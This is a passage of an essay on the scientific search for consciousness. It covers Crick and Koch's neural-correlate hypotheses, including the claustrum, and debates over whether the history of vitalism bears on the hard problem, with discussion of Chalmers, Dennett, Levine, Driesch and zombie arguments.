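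Crick told Horgan in 1991 that the theory was "a good, brave, first attempt" but that he doubted it would prove right. A few years later Chalmers said in a talk, *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, that the proposal had "faded away a little". In 2003 Crick and Koch wrote that they no longer thought synchronised firing was sufficient for the NCC.

By then they thought that groups of neurons form coalitions that compete, and that people are conscious of whatever the winning coalition represents. Synchrony might help a new coalition win, but the coalition could then continue without it. They added that a single bar in an otherwise empty field might cause no real competition and no synchrony. Since people can see such a bar, this suggests that synchrony isn't necessary for consciousness.

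### Ruling out the primary visual cortex

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. In 1995 Crick and Koch proposed that people are not directly conscious of activity there. A student's comment on Serendip quotes them as writing in 1998 that activity in V1 may be necessary for vivid visual consciousness, but "the firing of none of the neurons in V1 directly correlates" with what people see. On this view V1 is a bit like the retina, which provides the signals needed for sight but is not where conscious seeing happens. One of their reasons was that consciousness might require neurons that send signals to the front of the brain, and V1 in monkeys has no direct connections to that region.

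Some of the evidence comes from binocular rivalry, in which each eye is shown a different picture and the person sees first one and then the other. Sejnowski (2015), in *Consciousness*, reports that neurons in V1 respond to both pictures, whichever one the person is seeing. In higher visual areas, a larger share of neurons respond only to the picture the person sees.

The results were less clear-cut. In 1990 Crick and Koch themselves described experiments on monkeys in which most V1 neurons did not respond to the switches, but the firing of others tended to change with what the monkey apparently saw. These neurons might only have been responding to signals sent back from higher areas. If so, the hypothesis could still be right, but the recordings alone can't show whether this explanation is true.

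An intervention doesn't easily settle the question either. Avery's group could rule out protein by destroying it and finding that their extract still worked. Damage to V1 can cause blindsight, but one would expect this whether V1 were part of the NCC or only supplied it with information. The hypothesis has still lasted better than the 40-hertz theory, perhaps because it claims less. Even if it is correct, it rules out only one place where the NCC might be.

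### The claustrum and the unity of experience

Crick spent his last months studying the claustrum, a thin sheet of neurons beneath the cortex on each side of the brain. When Ramachandran visited him in July 2004, Crick told him at the door that he thought the secret of consciousness lay there. Crick died about a week later. Koch recalls in Scientific American's *Neuronal "Superhub" Might Generate Consciousness* that Crick dictated corrections to their manuscript from the clinic and, on his deathbed, hallucinated an argument with Koch about it.

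The paper, *What is the function of the claustrum?* (2005), started from the anatomy of the claustrum and the unity of experience. The claustrum receives input from almost all regions of the cortex and sends output back to almost all of them. Someone who holds a rose smells it, sees its red petals and feels it in their hand, yet has a single experience of a rose (the paper's example, as reported in Mind Hacks' *Francis Crick has left the building*, 2005). Different parts of the cortex deal with smell, sight and touch. If something has to bring their results together quickly, the claustrum seems to have the right connections. Crick and Koch compared it to the conductor of an orchestra.

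For the claustrum to act as a conductor, information about the smell of the rose would have to meet information about its colour somewhere inside it. According to *Hypotheses relating to the function of the claustrum*, Crick and Koch therefore suggested that waves of information could travel within the claustrum, and that its neurons might be especially sensitive to the timing of their inputs. They presented all this as speculation and discussed experiments that could test it.

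The most striking evidence in their favour came in 2014 from one patient, a 54-year-old woman whose doctors were using electrodes to find the source of her epileptic seizures. According to *The Claustrum in Relation to Seizures and Electrical Stimulation*, she became unresponsive when they passed a 14-milliamp current through an electrode near her left claustrum. She recovered when the current stopped, but had no memory of the episode.

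This was an intervention on the brain followed by an apparent loss of consciousness, which is much better evidence than a correlation. But a person who can't respond and later remembers nothing might still have had experiences at the time. *Human lesions and animal studies link the claustrum to perception, salience, sleep and pain* (Atilgan, Doody et al., 2022) gives other reasons for caution. The electrode was close to the claustrum but not in it, and surgeons had already removed part of the patient's temporal lobe on the same side. In a later study, doctors stimulated five other patients through electrodes that partly overlapped the claustrum. Four felt odd bodily sensations, such as hot flashes or pressure in the mouth, but none reported any change in awareness. The currents were weaker and briefer than in the first case, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other.

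Atilgan and colleagues also collected 38 published cases of people with damage to the claustrum. If the claustrum unifies experience, these patients might have trouble combining sight, sound and touch. Many had seizures or problems with thinking, movement or vision, but the review found no evidence of a specific difficulty in combining the senses. Eight had lost consciousness. In a separate study of combat veterans with head wounds, those with claustrum damage had not lost consciousness more often than the others, but they had been unconscious for longer.

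Such cases are hard to interpret because the damage nearly always extends to neighbouring tissue. Only seven of the 38 patients had damage more or less confined to the claustrum and the white matter beside it. One of the seven, who had Covid-19, had damage on both sides and was at first aggressive, disoriented and in a stupor. He later recovered completely, although scans still showed the damage. People who had one claustrum removed along with a tumour had no lasting impairment that doctors could find, perhaps because the other claustrum compensated. The human evidence is consistent with the claustrum helping to keep people awake and alert, but gives little support to the idea that it unifies experience.

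Newer work on animals is more favorable to part of the hypothesis. *Single neurons and networks in the mouse claustrum integrate input from widespread cortical sources* reports that individual neurons in the mouse claustrum respond to input from more than one region of the cortex. After prolonged silencing of the claustrum, the mice became less sensitive specifically to stimuli that involved several senses at once. So the claustrum probably combines information, at least in mice. But the mice could still respond to what they saw and felt, so they had not obviously stopped having experiences.

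In monkeys the claustrum looks more divided. Wulff and Mathur (2026), in *New functional insights from the monkey claustrum*, review a study of 91 macaques by Lei and colleagues, who found four zones, each connected to a different set of cortical areas. One zone connects mainly to visual areas, for example, and another to areas for touch and movement. Three zones do not overlap, and connections within the claustrum mostly stay inside a zone, which would make it hard for waves of information to spread across the whole sheet. The fourth zone, whose connections include the front of the brain, overlaps the other three and might link them. Wulff and Mathur think researchers may be moving towards agreement that, in waking animals, the claustrum supports cognitive control, roughly the ability to direct thought and behaviour towards a goal.

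Even if the claustrum turns out to combine information from all the senses, as Crick and Koch proposed, their inference would still be much weaker than the one from base pairing to copying, because wide connections don't imply anything so definite. A telephone exchange is connected to every phone in a town, but it doesn't combine the calls. The claustrum could instead be passing on signals, damping down activity or setting a rhythm for sleep, and researchers have proposed versions of all these. If it does combine signals, nothing in the anatomy shows why the result should be an experience. Using the word "unified" for both the wiring and the experience makes the inference from one to the other look stronger than it is.

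A defender of Crick and Koch could reply that this asks too much too soon. Nobody could have used Avery's discovery that DNA transforms bacteria to work out how DNA is copied, but biologists had to know which molecule to study before they could find its structure. Ramachandran similarly says that localisation was critical. The reply is fair, but Avery's group had much stronger evidence for DNA than anyone has for the claustrum.

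### The bet between Koch and Chalmers

At a conference in Germany in 1998, Koch bet Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear NCC within 25 years. In June 2023 he conceded that they had not, and gave Chalmers the wine. The two then made a new 25-year bet, according to Closer To Truth's *Crick and Koch's Neural Correlates of Consciousness*.

Koch lost a bet about the first stage of the programme, which was supposed to be the tractable one. By 2023 researchers had found plenty of candidates but did not agree on any. The result is less informative about the hard problem, because Koch could have won without solving it. Closer To Truth asks whether consciousness would have been explained by proving that one group of neurons was both necessary and sufficient for a particular experience. Avery's group could have won a similar bet about DNA in the 1940s, when nobody knew how a molecule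 could copy itself.

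## The argument that life once seemed just as inexplicable

People who remain hopeful about explaining consciousness, as Koch does, often point out that life once seemed just as inexplicable. LaPorte (2008), in *Might Overcoming the Explanatory Gap Be Like Overcoming Vitalism?*, observes that this hope is common but that people often leave it vague. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. Well-informed people once could not conceive how matter could be alive, and they concluded that physics and chemistry would never explain it.
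2. They were wrong, because they did not know the mechanisms.
3. People today who cannot conceive how matter could have experiences do not know the relevant mechanisms either.

The conclusion is that their failure to conceive it is only weak evidence that nobody can explain it.

People's puzzlement about experience is only weak evidence that it has no physical explanation, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose someone initially thinks experience is as likely to have a physical explanation as not. People are certain to find experience puzzling if it has no such explanation, and, say, 90 percent likely to find it puzzling if it has one that nobody has discovered yet. Learning that people are puzzled should then raise the probability that there is no explanation from 50 percent to only about 53 percent. The history of vitalism is a reason to choose a figure as high as 90 percent.

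However high that figure is, the argument can't bring the probability below the 50 percent it started from. At most it cancels an objection, without giving any reason to think that a mechanism for experience exists. People who have long failed to see how something could be done are sometimes right that it can't be. For more than two thousand years nobody could construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, but the question stayed open until 1882, when Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that it is impossible.

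### Dennett's imagined vitalist

In the best-known version of the argument, *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness* (1996), the philosopher Dennett imagines a vitalist talking to molecular biologists. The vitalist grants that they may explain reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair, but calls these the easy problems. The hard problem, the vitalist says, is explaining life itself, since we can imagine something that did all these things and still wasn't alive. Dennett would answer that the vitalist's "exercise in imagination has misfired". In his view, once biologists have explained everything living things do, nothing called life is left over to explain. He thinks the same is true of experience.

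Chalmers replies that explaining functions is not enough to explain experience, and Dennett says this is flatly mistaken. The things that impress Dennett about his own consciousness include being moved to tears by a memory and being unable to keep more than a few things in mind at once. He counts all of these as functions. He thinks that if we subtract them, nothing remains except some people's odd conviction that something remains.

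Dennett also thinks it is a mistake to postpone the hard problem. The work of understanding what we see begins in the retina, but brain scientists once treated vision as if the eye sent a picture to a screen somewhere in the brain, where that work could begin. Anyone who postponed the topic of understanding was therefore bound to misdescribe how vision works. Dennett accuses Crick of the same mistake for setting aside the redness of red and hoping for the best. In *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, Dennett (2018) suggests that researchers should ask what something enables or changes once it enters consciousness. He expects their answers to dismantle the hard problem piece by piece.

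The warning about vision is good, but postponing a question is not always a mistake. Sturtevant's map was correct even though he postponed the question of what genes are.

The philosopher Patricia Churchland argued in *The Hornswoggle Problem* (1996) that mysteriousness is a fact about what people currently know, not a property of the problem. She added that people are bad at judging in advance which problems are hard. Before 1953, many scientists expected gene copying to be a harder problem than protein folding, but gene copying was solved first.

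Searle needs to assume less than Dennett does. In his review of Koch's book, he takes it for granted that the brain causes conscious states and sees the scientific task as finding out how. He can therefore accept that experience is more than the performance of functions and still think it seems mysterious only because nobody knows the mechanism.

Koch compares consciousness with heredity in particular. In the last chapter of *The Quest for Consciousness*, written as an interview with an imaginary journalist and reprinted in the magazine Engineering & Science, he says that the structure of DNA led to an understanding of heredity that was beyond earlier generations of chemists and biologists. Knowing which neurons produce a particular experience, and how they connect and fire, might bring a similar breakthrough. When the journalist calls this "a fond dream", Koch answers that perhaps it is,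 but that he sees no credible alternative.

### Explaining experience one property at a time

The neuroscientist Anil Seth proposes studying consciousness the way biologists studied life. They explained the properties of living things one at a time, and the mystery of life gradually faded. Quanta Magazine's *Anil Seth Finds Consciousness in Life’s Push Against Entropy* quotes his book *Being You* (2021) on the puzzle of how billions of neurons, each "a tiny biological machine", give rise to a conscious experience. Instead of attacking that puzzle directly, Seth would work on what he calls the "real problem", which is to explain, predict and control the properties of experience in terms of what happens in the brain and body. Researchers might ask, for example, why a visual experience presents objects laid out in space when a mood does not.

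In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, the philosopher Godfrey-Smith gives a similar account of what happened to the problem of explaining life. Biologists now have theories of how organisms use energy, develop, reproduce and evolve, and these theories leave nothing for vitalism to explain. But biologists have never settled which of these activities, or which combination, makes something alive. Textbooks contain only a few general remarks on that question, in an early chapter.

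This is encouraging for Seth, because it means a science can succeed without answering the question that first puzzled people. It also suggests a way his programme could mislead us. People might stop worrying about the hard problem because they had other results to think about, which would not show that anyone had solved it.

Godfrey-Smith gives another reason to distrust our intuitions about matter, one that does not depend on history. In the early 1700s the philosopher Leibniz imagined enlarging a thinking machine until one could walk around inside it, as in a mill. He said that we would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. But a cell is very unlike a mill. Its molecules are all in constant random motion, and water molecules strike each larger molecule trillions of times a second. Cells work by nudging this motion in useful directions. Few people have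 any intuitive sense of what such a system can do, so it is not clear why we should trust their intuitions about its limits.

Leibniz could answer that he would not find a perception in a storm of molecules either. Godfrey-Smith accepts that explaining perception will require a higher level of description than the inside of a cell. But he also points out, following Nagel, that we imagine having a feeling and imagine seeing a brain in different ways, so we could imagine one without the other even if the feeling were a process in the brain.

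Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025) make one of the most recent comparisons between consciousness and life in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, their introduction to a Royal Society journal issue dedicated to Dennett's memory. They consider the mystery of consciousness "similar to the mystery of life", which people a few centuries ago attributed to a divine spark or *élan vital* (vital force). Life turned out to be many processes, each with a mechanism. They think this is also a reason not to define consciousness too early, and they present their optimism as a bet.

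### What Driesch saw in sea urchins

Some serious biologists were still vitalists in the twentieth century. The most important was Hans Driesch, a German embryologist who began as a mechanist and changed his mind largely because of his own experiments. The philosopher Ghyslain Bolduc traces this change in a chapter of *Vitalism and Its Legacy in Twentieth Century Life Sciences and Philosophy*, a 2023 collection edited by Donohue and Wolfe.

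In 1888 Wilhelm Roux reported that he had destroyed one cell of a two-cell frog embryo with a hot needle, and that the other had grown into half an embryo. This suggested that each cell receives only the hereditary material for its own part of the body. A few years later Driesch shook two-cell sea urchin embryos in water until the cells separated. At first each cell divided as if it were making half an embryo, but the next morning Driesch found complete swimming larvae, half the normal size.

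Driesch spent several years looking for a mechanical explanation. In 1894 he proposed that every nucleus contains what is needed for the whole animal, and that chemical signals from certain places in the embryo, such as its poles, determine what each cell becomes. This was close in outline to the modern view. But in 1895 he cut older embryos in two across the middle, so that each half lacked one pole. Each half still replaced its missing parts and formed a smaller gut with normal proportions. Driesch could not see how half an embryo could set up a new system of signals to suit its new size, and by 1899 he had become a vitalist.

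Driesch set out his main argument in lectures published in 1908. In a row of ten cells, cells 1 to 6 might be able to form a complete animal by themselves, and so might cells 3 to 8. Cell 5 is next to last in the first group and third in the second, so it would have to become a different part of the body in each. The same is true of any other piece one might cut out. If a machine were responsible, every piece would have to contain the entire machine, and every cell would have to be able to play any part in it. Driesch thought no machine "imaginable in physics and chemistry" could be like that. He concluded that something nonphysical, which he called entelechy, guides the embryo towards its proper form. He held that it has no location in space and works by holding back some of the chemical reactions that would otherwise take place.

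Driesch had excellent evidence that embryos can adjust to damage in ways that no known machine could. He had no separate evidence for the entelechy, and believed in it because he had ruled out every alternative he could think of. The biologist Edwin Conklin suggested in 1929 that Driesch had ruled out only the machines he had in mind.

Driesch therefore fits the first premise of the argument well, as does Bateson, who could not believe that particles of chromatin conferred the properties of life. But neither was much like Dennett's imagined vitalist, who accepts that chemistry explains everything living things do. Driesch denied that chemistry could explain how half an embryo makes a whole larva. The history supports the modest argument that puzzled people may be missing a mechanism, but it gives much weaker support to Dennett's claim that nothing is left to explain once we understand the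 functions.

Many well-informed people never found life inexplicable. Godfrey-Smith notes that Descartes took a mechanistic view of life in the seventeenth century and still saw the relation between mind and matter as a fundamental problem. So Descartes, at least, was puzzled by the mind for reasons that did not apply to life.

### How biologists did without the entelechy

Biologists took most of a century to explain what Driesch had seen. The American zoologist Charles Child began by questioning Driesch's description, some of which was not quite true. Child argued that parts of an embryo are never completely interchangeable, and that a piece develops normal proportions only approximately, and only if it is of a certain size.

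Child's own explanation, published in 1915, was that cells develop into different tissues because the rate of metabolism varies across the embryo. He thought the rate was highest at certain points and fell with distance from them, so the rate in any region depended on its position.

In the 1920s Hilde Mangold, who worked with the embryologist Hans Spemann, took a small piece of tissue from the edge of the opening through which cells move inside a newt embryo and grafted it onto another embryo. The graft made the surrounding host tissue form a second embryo. Ordinary tissue could therefore organise its neighbours, which was part of what Driesch had used the entelechy to explain. Spemann still regarded Driesch's problem as unsolved.

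In 1969 the biologist Lewis Wolpert restated the problem in terms of the French flag. Each cell in a row can turn blue, white or red, and the row must always form three equal stripes, however many cells it has. One answer is a chemical whose concentration falls steadily from 100 at one end to 0 at the other. Cells turn blue if they detect more than 67, red if they detect less than 33, and white otherwise. If someone cuts the row in half, and the cells at the ends of each piece restore the values of 100 and 0, the concentration will fall twice as steeply. Each piece will then form a complete small flag, an adjustment that Driesch could not imagine a machine making.

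Biologists later found a chemical of roughly this kind in fruit fly embryos, a protein made from a gene called *bicoid*. It forms a gradient from head to tail. Other genes respond to the amount present, which turns a smooth gradient into sharply defined regions. Real embryos are more complicated than the flag, and Wolpert admitted in 1989 that his original theory had "tried to do too much".

The double helix accounts for a different part of what Driesch saw. He had objected that no machine is contained whole in each of its parts, but template copying gives every part of an embryo the full set of genes. The cells differ because they switch on different genes, a process that François Jacob and Jacques Monod worked on around 1961. Even people looking for a decisive discovery didn't always choose the double helix. Aicardi reports that in 1972 Brenner told the mathematician Kurt Gödel about binding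 sites, the places where a protein attaches to particular molecules, and Gödel said, "This is the end of vitalism."

### Crick's campaign against vitalism

Most biologists had given up on vitalism well before 1953, while many of these mechanisms were still unknown, partly because it had not helped them discover anything. The zoologist Ernest MacBride complained in 1913 that the entelechy was "barren", because it neither connected known facts nor led to new ones. Driesch himself conceded that vitalism had nothing to do with the progress of zoology as a pure science. His experiments were much more useful, and Spemann and Wolpert both used the problem he had set to guide their own research. Driesch had correctly identified what needed explaining, though he was wrong that no mechanism could explain it.

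This makes the second premise slightly too simple. Biologists did eventually find the mechanisms, but many had stopped believing in vital forces while development was still unexplained. Some who rejected vitalism also didn't think that chemistry was enough to explain life. *The conquest of vitalism or the eclipse of organicism* (2013) describes the excitement in the 1930s over organicism, roughly the view that biologists have to study an organism as an organised whole, and questions the usual story of organicism's rise and fall.

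In 1964 the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky told American zoologists that vitalism had been a dead issue for at least half a century. He compared research to refute it to using heavy artillery on mosquitoes. However, Aicardi cites the historian Robert Bud's finding that people in England were still arguing fiercely about vitalism in the 1950s and well into the 1960s. Both accounts could be right, since few working biologists were vitalists by then, but the wider public may not have followed them.

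Crick thought that vitalism, the belief that a special force directs living things, was still a danger. He gave the first of his 1966 lectures on the subject in Seattle, under the title "Is Vitalism Dead?", and his answer was no. He published the lectures that year as *Of Molecules and Men*. He warned vitalists that "what everyone believed yesterday, and you believe today, only cranks will believe tomorrow". He also predicted, wrongly, that engineers would be able to assemble a living organism molecule by molecule by the turn of the century.

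Crick recalled in the book that the border between living and nonliving things had seemed "infinitely mysterious" not many years before, and that it took an act of faith to expect a physical explanation. His firsthand account directly supports the first premise. But Crick had helped solve the mystery, which may have made it easy to exaggerate how deep it had seemed.

It is less clear who the vitalists were. The historian Erik Peterson, in another chapter of the book edited by Donohue and Wolfe, argues that most of Crick's targets did not believe in any vital force. One of them was the physicist Walter Elsasser, who thought that organisms were too complex for anyone to trace their behaviour back to physics. For example, if a mould uses a thousand genes to make penicillin and each can be normal or mutated, there are about 10³⁰⁰ combinations, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable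 universe. Elsasser inferred that biology would always need principles of its own. He may have been wrong, but his claim was about the limits of human calculation rather than a vital force. Crick later admitted that he hadn't really read Elsasser's recent work. He was also astonished that one of his categories of vitalist would include Delbrück, who had hoped that biology would reveal new laws of physics.

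The embryologist C. H. Waddington reviewed the book for *Nature* in 1967 and objected that Crick had confused two kinds of vitalism. Objective vitalists think that no purely physical system could behave as living things do, and Waddington doubted that many scientists still believed this. Subjective vitalists point to the gap between any description of neurons and the experience of being conscious. Waddington thought it "irrefutable" that the description and the experience belong to different logical realms. Crick replied that he and Waddington differed only in emphasis, and admitted that he had never thought about these questions in detail. The later discoveries about embryos resolved Driesch's objection, because he was an objective vitalist. A subjective vitalist could accept every one of those discoveries and still ask why anyone feels anything.

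## The argument that experience, unlike heredity, is not a function

Chalmers turned that leftover question into an argument that consciousness is unlike anything biologists have explained. Heredity was always a question about what something in the cell does, so when biologists found a mechanism that does it, they had nothing left to explain. He thinks experience is different because the word "experience" doesn't refer to something the brain does, so neuroscientists could find a mechanism for everything the brain does and still not have explained why any of it feels like anything.

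### Copying a gene and telling colours apart

Chalmers uses "function" to mean any causal role in producing a system's behaviour, whether or not it serves a purpose. Copying a gene and telling red from green are both functions in this sense.

Suppose someone accepts that the two chains of a DNA molecule separate, that A joins only with T and G only with C, and that the cell builds a complete new partner on each chain. They can't then deny that the result is two molecules with the original sequence, because that would mean some base had no partner or the wrong one, which they have already ruled out. They could doubt that cells work this way, which is why Meselson and Stahl's experiment was worth doing. But if cells do work this way, nobody can sensibly ask why the sequence got copied.

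Chalmers makes the same point about genes. If someone granted that DNA stores and transmits hereditary information but complained that nobody had explained how it is a gene, they would be making a conceptual mistake, because being a gene just means storing and transmitting that information.

Suppose neuroscientists have a complete account of how a shopper picks out the ripe tomatoes. Light of different wavelengths excites the receptors in the eye to different degrees, nerve cells compare the signals, and other cells use the result to guide the hand and produce the word "red". Someone who accepted this account but denied that the shopper can tell the colours apart would be confused. But one could still ask why red looks like anything to the shopper, and why this sorting doesn't go on "in the dark". Chalmers thinks that asking this is not a conceptual mistake.

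Chalmers applied the argument to Crick and Koch's 40-hertz theory. If the theory had worked, it would have explained how the brain binds an object's colour to its shape and holds both in memory, but not why binding and memory should come with experience. He added that if we knew that, the details about neurons would be "just the icing on the cake".

These examples rest on a general claim about physical explanation. Physical theories describe how things are arranged and how the arrangement changes over time, which Chalmers calls structure and dynamics. He thinks we can derive only more facts about structure and dynamics from such descriptions. In his view, these facts can explain copying, digestion or memory but not experience, whether they come from neurophysiology, chaos theory or quantum mechanics. He allows that they might explain relations between experiences, such as why orange looks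 more like red than like blue.

This claim is also why Chalmers is unmoved by the history of vitalism. In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, a reply to his critics, he writes that there was never a hard problem of life, "even for vitalists". Vitalists asked how a mere physical system could reproduce or repair itself. The vital spirit was a hypothesis meant to answer that question, so biologists could drop it once they had a better answer. Experience, by contrast, is the thing that needs explaining, not a hypothesis put forward to explain something else. Garrett (2006), in *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness*, argues instead that the analogy with vitalism has merit and calls for scepticism.

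Dennett, who imagined a vitalist posing a hard problem of life, said that nothing remains of consciousness if we subtract its functions. Chalmers replies with an analogy from the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg. If we subtract the hue from a colour, arguably nothing worth calling a colour remains, but a colour also has brightness and saturation, so it isn't just a hue. Similarly, experience might be impossible without functions and still be more than functions.

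Chalmers admits that his arguments start from a concept of consciousness already distinct from discrimination, report and other functions. Dennett rejects that starting point. Chalmers thinks the burden of proof is on Dennett, because in informal surveys most people said that something more than functions needs explaining, even at Tufts, Dennett's own university. The surveys are decent evidence of what people mean by "experience", but much weaker evidence that people are right about what experience is.

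### Levine's explanatory gap

Philosophers often discuss a simple example based on outdated neuroscience, the claim that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. Saul Kripke compared it with the claim that heat is the motion of molecules. It seems at first that either claim could have been false. Kripke argued that this impression is mistaken for heat, because someone who thinks they are imagining heat without moving molecules is really imagining something else that feels hot. The same explanation fails for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Kripke concluded that pain is not a physical process.

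Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, used the same comparison to reach a weaker conclusion. Before people knew about molecules, they thought of heat as whatever makes mercury expand, some gases rise and people feel warm. Physics and chemistry show how moving molecules can do these things. C-fibres explain much about pain too. If a sharp object pierces the skin and excites nerve endings, and these excite C-fibres that make the person pull away, then we know how pain protects people from injury. But this doesn't explain why pain feels the way it does.

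Levine illustrates the gap with an apple and a cucumber. Nothing in the complete physical account of someone seeing a ripe apple seems to make it fit the look of the apple better than the look of a cucumber, and we can just as easily imagine the two looks swapped. Nobody who understands base pairing can imagine a chain of DNA swapping partners in this way.

Levine considers the objection that explanations have to stop somewhere. Physicists do not derive the strength of gravity from anything deeper, and few people object. He answers that we expect such brute facts in basic physics. Consciousness, however, seems to occur only in large and highly organised systems, and we normally expect to explain what such systems do in terms of their parts.

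His answer is also awkward for Chalmers, who proposes to treat experience as a basic feature of nature and look for laws that connect it to physical processes. Nineteenth-century physicists similarly added electric charge to their list of basic properties when they could not explain electromagnetism mechanically. Basic laws that applied only to brains would be very odd, but if the laws applied to everything, even a thermostat might have some simple experience. Chalmers explored this possibility in *The Conscious Mind*, and Searle called it absurd. In their 1997 exchange in *The New York Review of Books*, Chalmers said he was agnostic about it.

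The gap also limits what scientists could learn from a perfect correlation. Levine imagines aliens who behave exactly as if they were in pain, but whose nervous systems run on fluid and valves. If we knew what about C-fibres makes pain hurt, we could check whether the valves have it too. Similarly, biologists know why DNA can serve as a template for copying, so they can work out that RNA could too. But if all we know is that C-fibres fire whenever people are in pain, we can't tell whether pain is the firing of C-fibres or something more general that the aliens share.

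This shows that people don't understand how experience could be physical, but, as Levine himself says, it doesn't show that experience is not physical. He has since become less confident that physicalism, the view that everything is physical, can close the gap. According to Closer to Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, he has moved towards strong emergentism, roughly the view that experience arises from physical systems as something new that can't be reduced to them.

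### Zombies

Chalmers does think that experience is not physical, and his best-known argument for this uses zombies. These are not the ones in films. A philosophical zombie is physically identical to a person and behaves in exactly the same way, but has no experiences. Almost nobody believes that zombies exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies*, the simplest version of the argument is:

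1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. Whatever is conceivable is possible.
3. Therefore zombies are possible.

If zombies are possible, the physical facts don't determine whether anyone has experiences. Kripke put this in terms of God creating the world. After putting every particle in place, God would still have had to do something more to make people conscious, but not to make genes. Chalmers says that a world physically identical to ours but without genes is "not even remotely conceivable".

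The argument depends on what "conceivable" means. In a loose sense, a child can conceive that pi is an exact fraction, even though this is impossible. So the argument needs a stricter sense, in which something is conceivable only if nobody could rule it out by reasoning alone. It is much harder to know that zombies are conceivable in this sense, since the idea might contain a contradiction that no one has noticed. Such contradictions can be hard to find, and most people who learn that pi is not a fraction could not prove it themselves.

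Chalmers accepts that his own sense that zombies are conceivable isn't enough, so he supports it with other arguments. In one, tiny people take over the work of your neurons, each using a phone to pass on one neuron's signals. It seems reasonable to wonder whether this system would be conscious, and Chalmers asks why it should be less reasonable to wonder the same about a system made of neurons. This makes the idea of a zombie more vivid, but someone who merely lacked the right theory of consciousness would also wonder about both systems. Robert Kirk, who helped introduce zombies into philosophy in 1974 and argued that they were possible, later argued that they are not even conceivable.

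A zombie who smells coffee will say "I love that smell", because its brain is the same as a coffee lover's. Experience plays no part in causing the zombie to say this, so it is hard to see how experience could be needed to explain why people say it. Chalmers accepts that scientists could explain what people do, including what they say about consciousness, without mentioning consciousness. Searle finds this incredible. He thinks that when he says he is in pain, it is often because he is in pain.

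In The New York Review of Books, Searle also attacked the argument itself. He agreed that we can imagine a world with the same physical features as ours but without consciousness, but only by imagining different laws of nature. With different laws, he argued, pigs could fly, but that would not show that flying is nonphysical. Chalmers answered that a world with flying pigs would have extra matter several metres above the ground, so it would not be physically identical to ours. Searle replied that Chalmers had assumed what he was supposed to prove, because if consciousness is a physical feature of brains, then a world without it isn't physically identical to ours either.

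Searle has a point, since the argument depends heavily on what "physical" means, but his reply doesn't make consciousness any easier to explain. Once we know where all the particles are, we know where the pigs are without needing a special law about pigs. Searle says we could similarly derive that a brain is conscious from the facts of nature "including the laws". But those laws must include the ones by which brains cause consciousness, and nobody knows what those are or why they hold.

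Many physicalists instead reject the second premise. They grant that zombies are conceivable but argue that zombies are impossible, because experience is a brain process and an identity needs no further explanation.

### What the vitalists got wrong, and what nobody settled

LaPorte also thinks the comparison with vitalism fails, but he argues from what vitalists believed. His main target is Searle, who said of consciousness in a 1996 lecture that "We've been in this situation before". Searle thought biologists had dispelled the mystery of life by learning more about its mechanisms. LaPorte answers that "vitalism" named a loose collection of views. Experiments refuted some of them, but those were never much like the explanatory gap.

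One vitalist claim was that only living things can make organic chemicals. In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a substance found in urine, by heating ammonia with cyanate. Vitalism survived, although textbooks often say that this experiment ended it. The chemist Jöns Jacob Berzelius concluded that urea must not be fully organic. Wöhler had also got his cyanate from an animal's horn, so perhaps the process still needed a living thing. In 1845 Hermann Kolbe removed this objection by making acetic acid from purely inorganic materials. Vitalists then made narrower claims. Decades after Wöhler's experiment, Pasteur was still arguing, wrongly, that fermentation needs living organisms.

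LaPorte argues that vitalists and their opponents could agree that making the chemical without help from anything living would settle such a question. Chemists didn't need to understand how urea formed to make it. Building a conscious machine would not close the explanatory gap in the same way, because even if we were certain the machine was conscious, we could still ask why it was.

Other vitalists believed in special forces. The anatomist Xavier Bichat thought that living bodies had their own forces, comparable to the ones Newton had discovered. The chemist Justus Liebig thought that ordinary chemistry could account for digestion only if a vital force regulated it. Both were making claims about which forces exist, as a physicist might, rather than about spirits, and no one found the forces they proposed.

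LaPorte treats Driesch in much the same way. He says the question was whether mechanical laws direct the growth of an embryo, not how any mechanical law ever could. This seems to oversimplify Driesch, who argued that no machine imaginable in physics and chemistry could do what his sea urchins did. He thought he had found a limit on mechanisms in general, and he was wrong, which gives Searle some support. But Driesch and his opponents agreed about what a mechanism would have to do, which was to turn half an embryo into a complete small larva.

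Some vitalists did have a problem like the explanatory gap. As late as 1939, L. R. Wheeler argued that consciousness and free will were among the best reasons to be a vitalist. Biologists mostly stopped discussing this problem and left it to philosophers, rather than answering it by discovering a mechanism. LaPorte notes that if a mechanism had answered it, Searle's own question about consciousness would already have an answer, and he would not need an analogy.

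LaPorte lists two other vitalist views that mechanisms never refuted. One was that biology is not just applied chemistry and physics, and the other was that life is an emergent property, something new that arises when matter is organised in the right way. The nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard called his position "physical vitalism". He accepted that physics and chemistry determine what happens in the body, but thought biology had its own problems and its own point of view. Many biologists still agree with him. Ernst Mayr wrote that the discoveries about DNA had not reduced genetics to chemistry, since chemistry textbooks don't contain the concepts of gene, genotype or segregation.

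However, these two views are not much like the explanatory gap. Kitcher also thought that genetics was not reducible to chemistry, but he was not puzzled about how DNA gets copied. A science can keep its own concepts without any mystery about how its mechanisms work. That leaves consciousness as the only item on LaPorte's list that closely resembles the gap, because it is the same problem. The history therefore contains no case in which a mechanism closed a gap of this kind or the gap turned out to be permanent.

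LaPorte also uses an example to contrast digestion with pain. If food in a healthy stomach failed to break down as chemists predict, they would have to correct their chemistry. But suppose a wounded soldier's C-fibres fired normally, and the soldier tasted beer whenever they did. Scientists would have to revise what they believed about C-fibres and pain, but perhaps nothing they believed about how neurons fire. The soldier's brain damage weakens the example, because a neuroscientist could conclude that pain depends on more of the brain than the C-fibres. Showing that pain can differ while everything physical stays the same would require two people with identical brains and different experiences, which brings us back to cases like zombies.

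### Baetu's test for false positives

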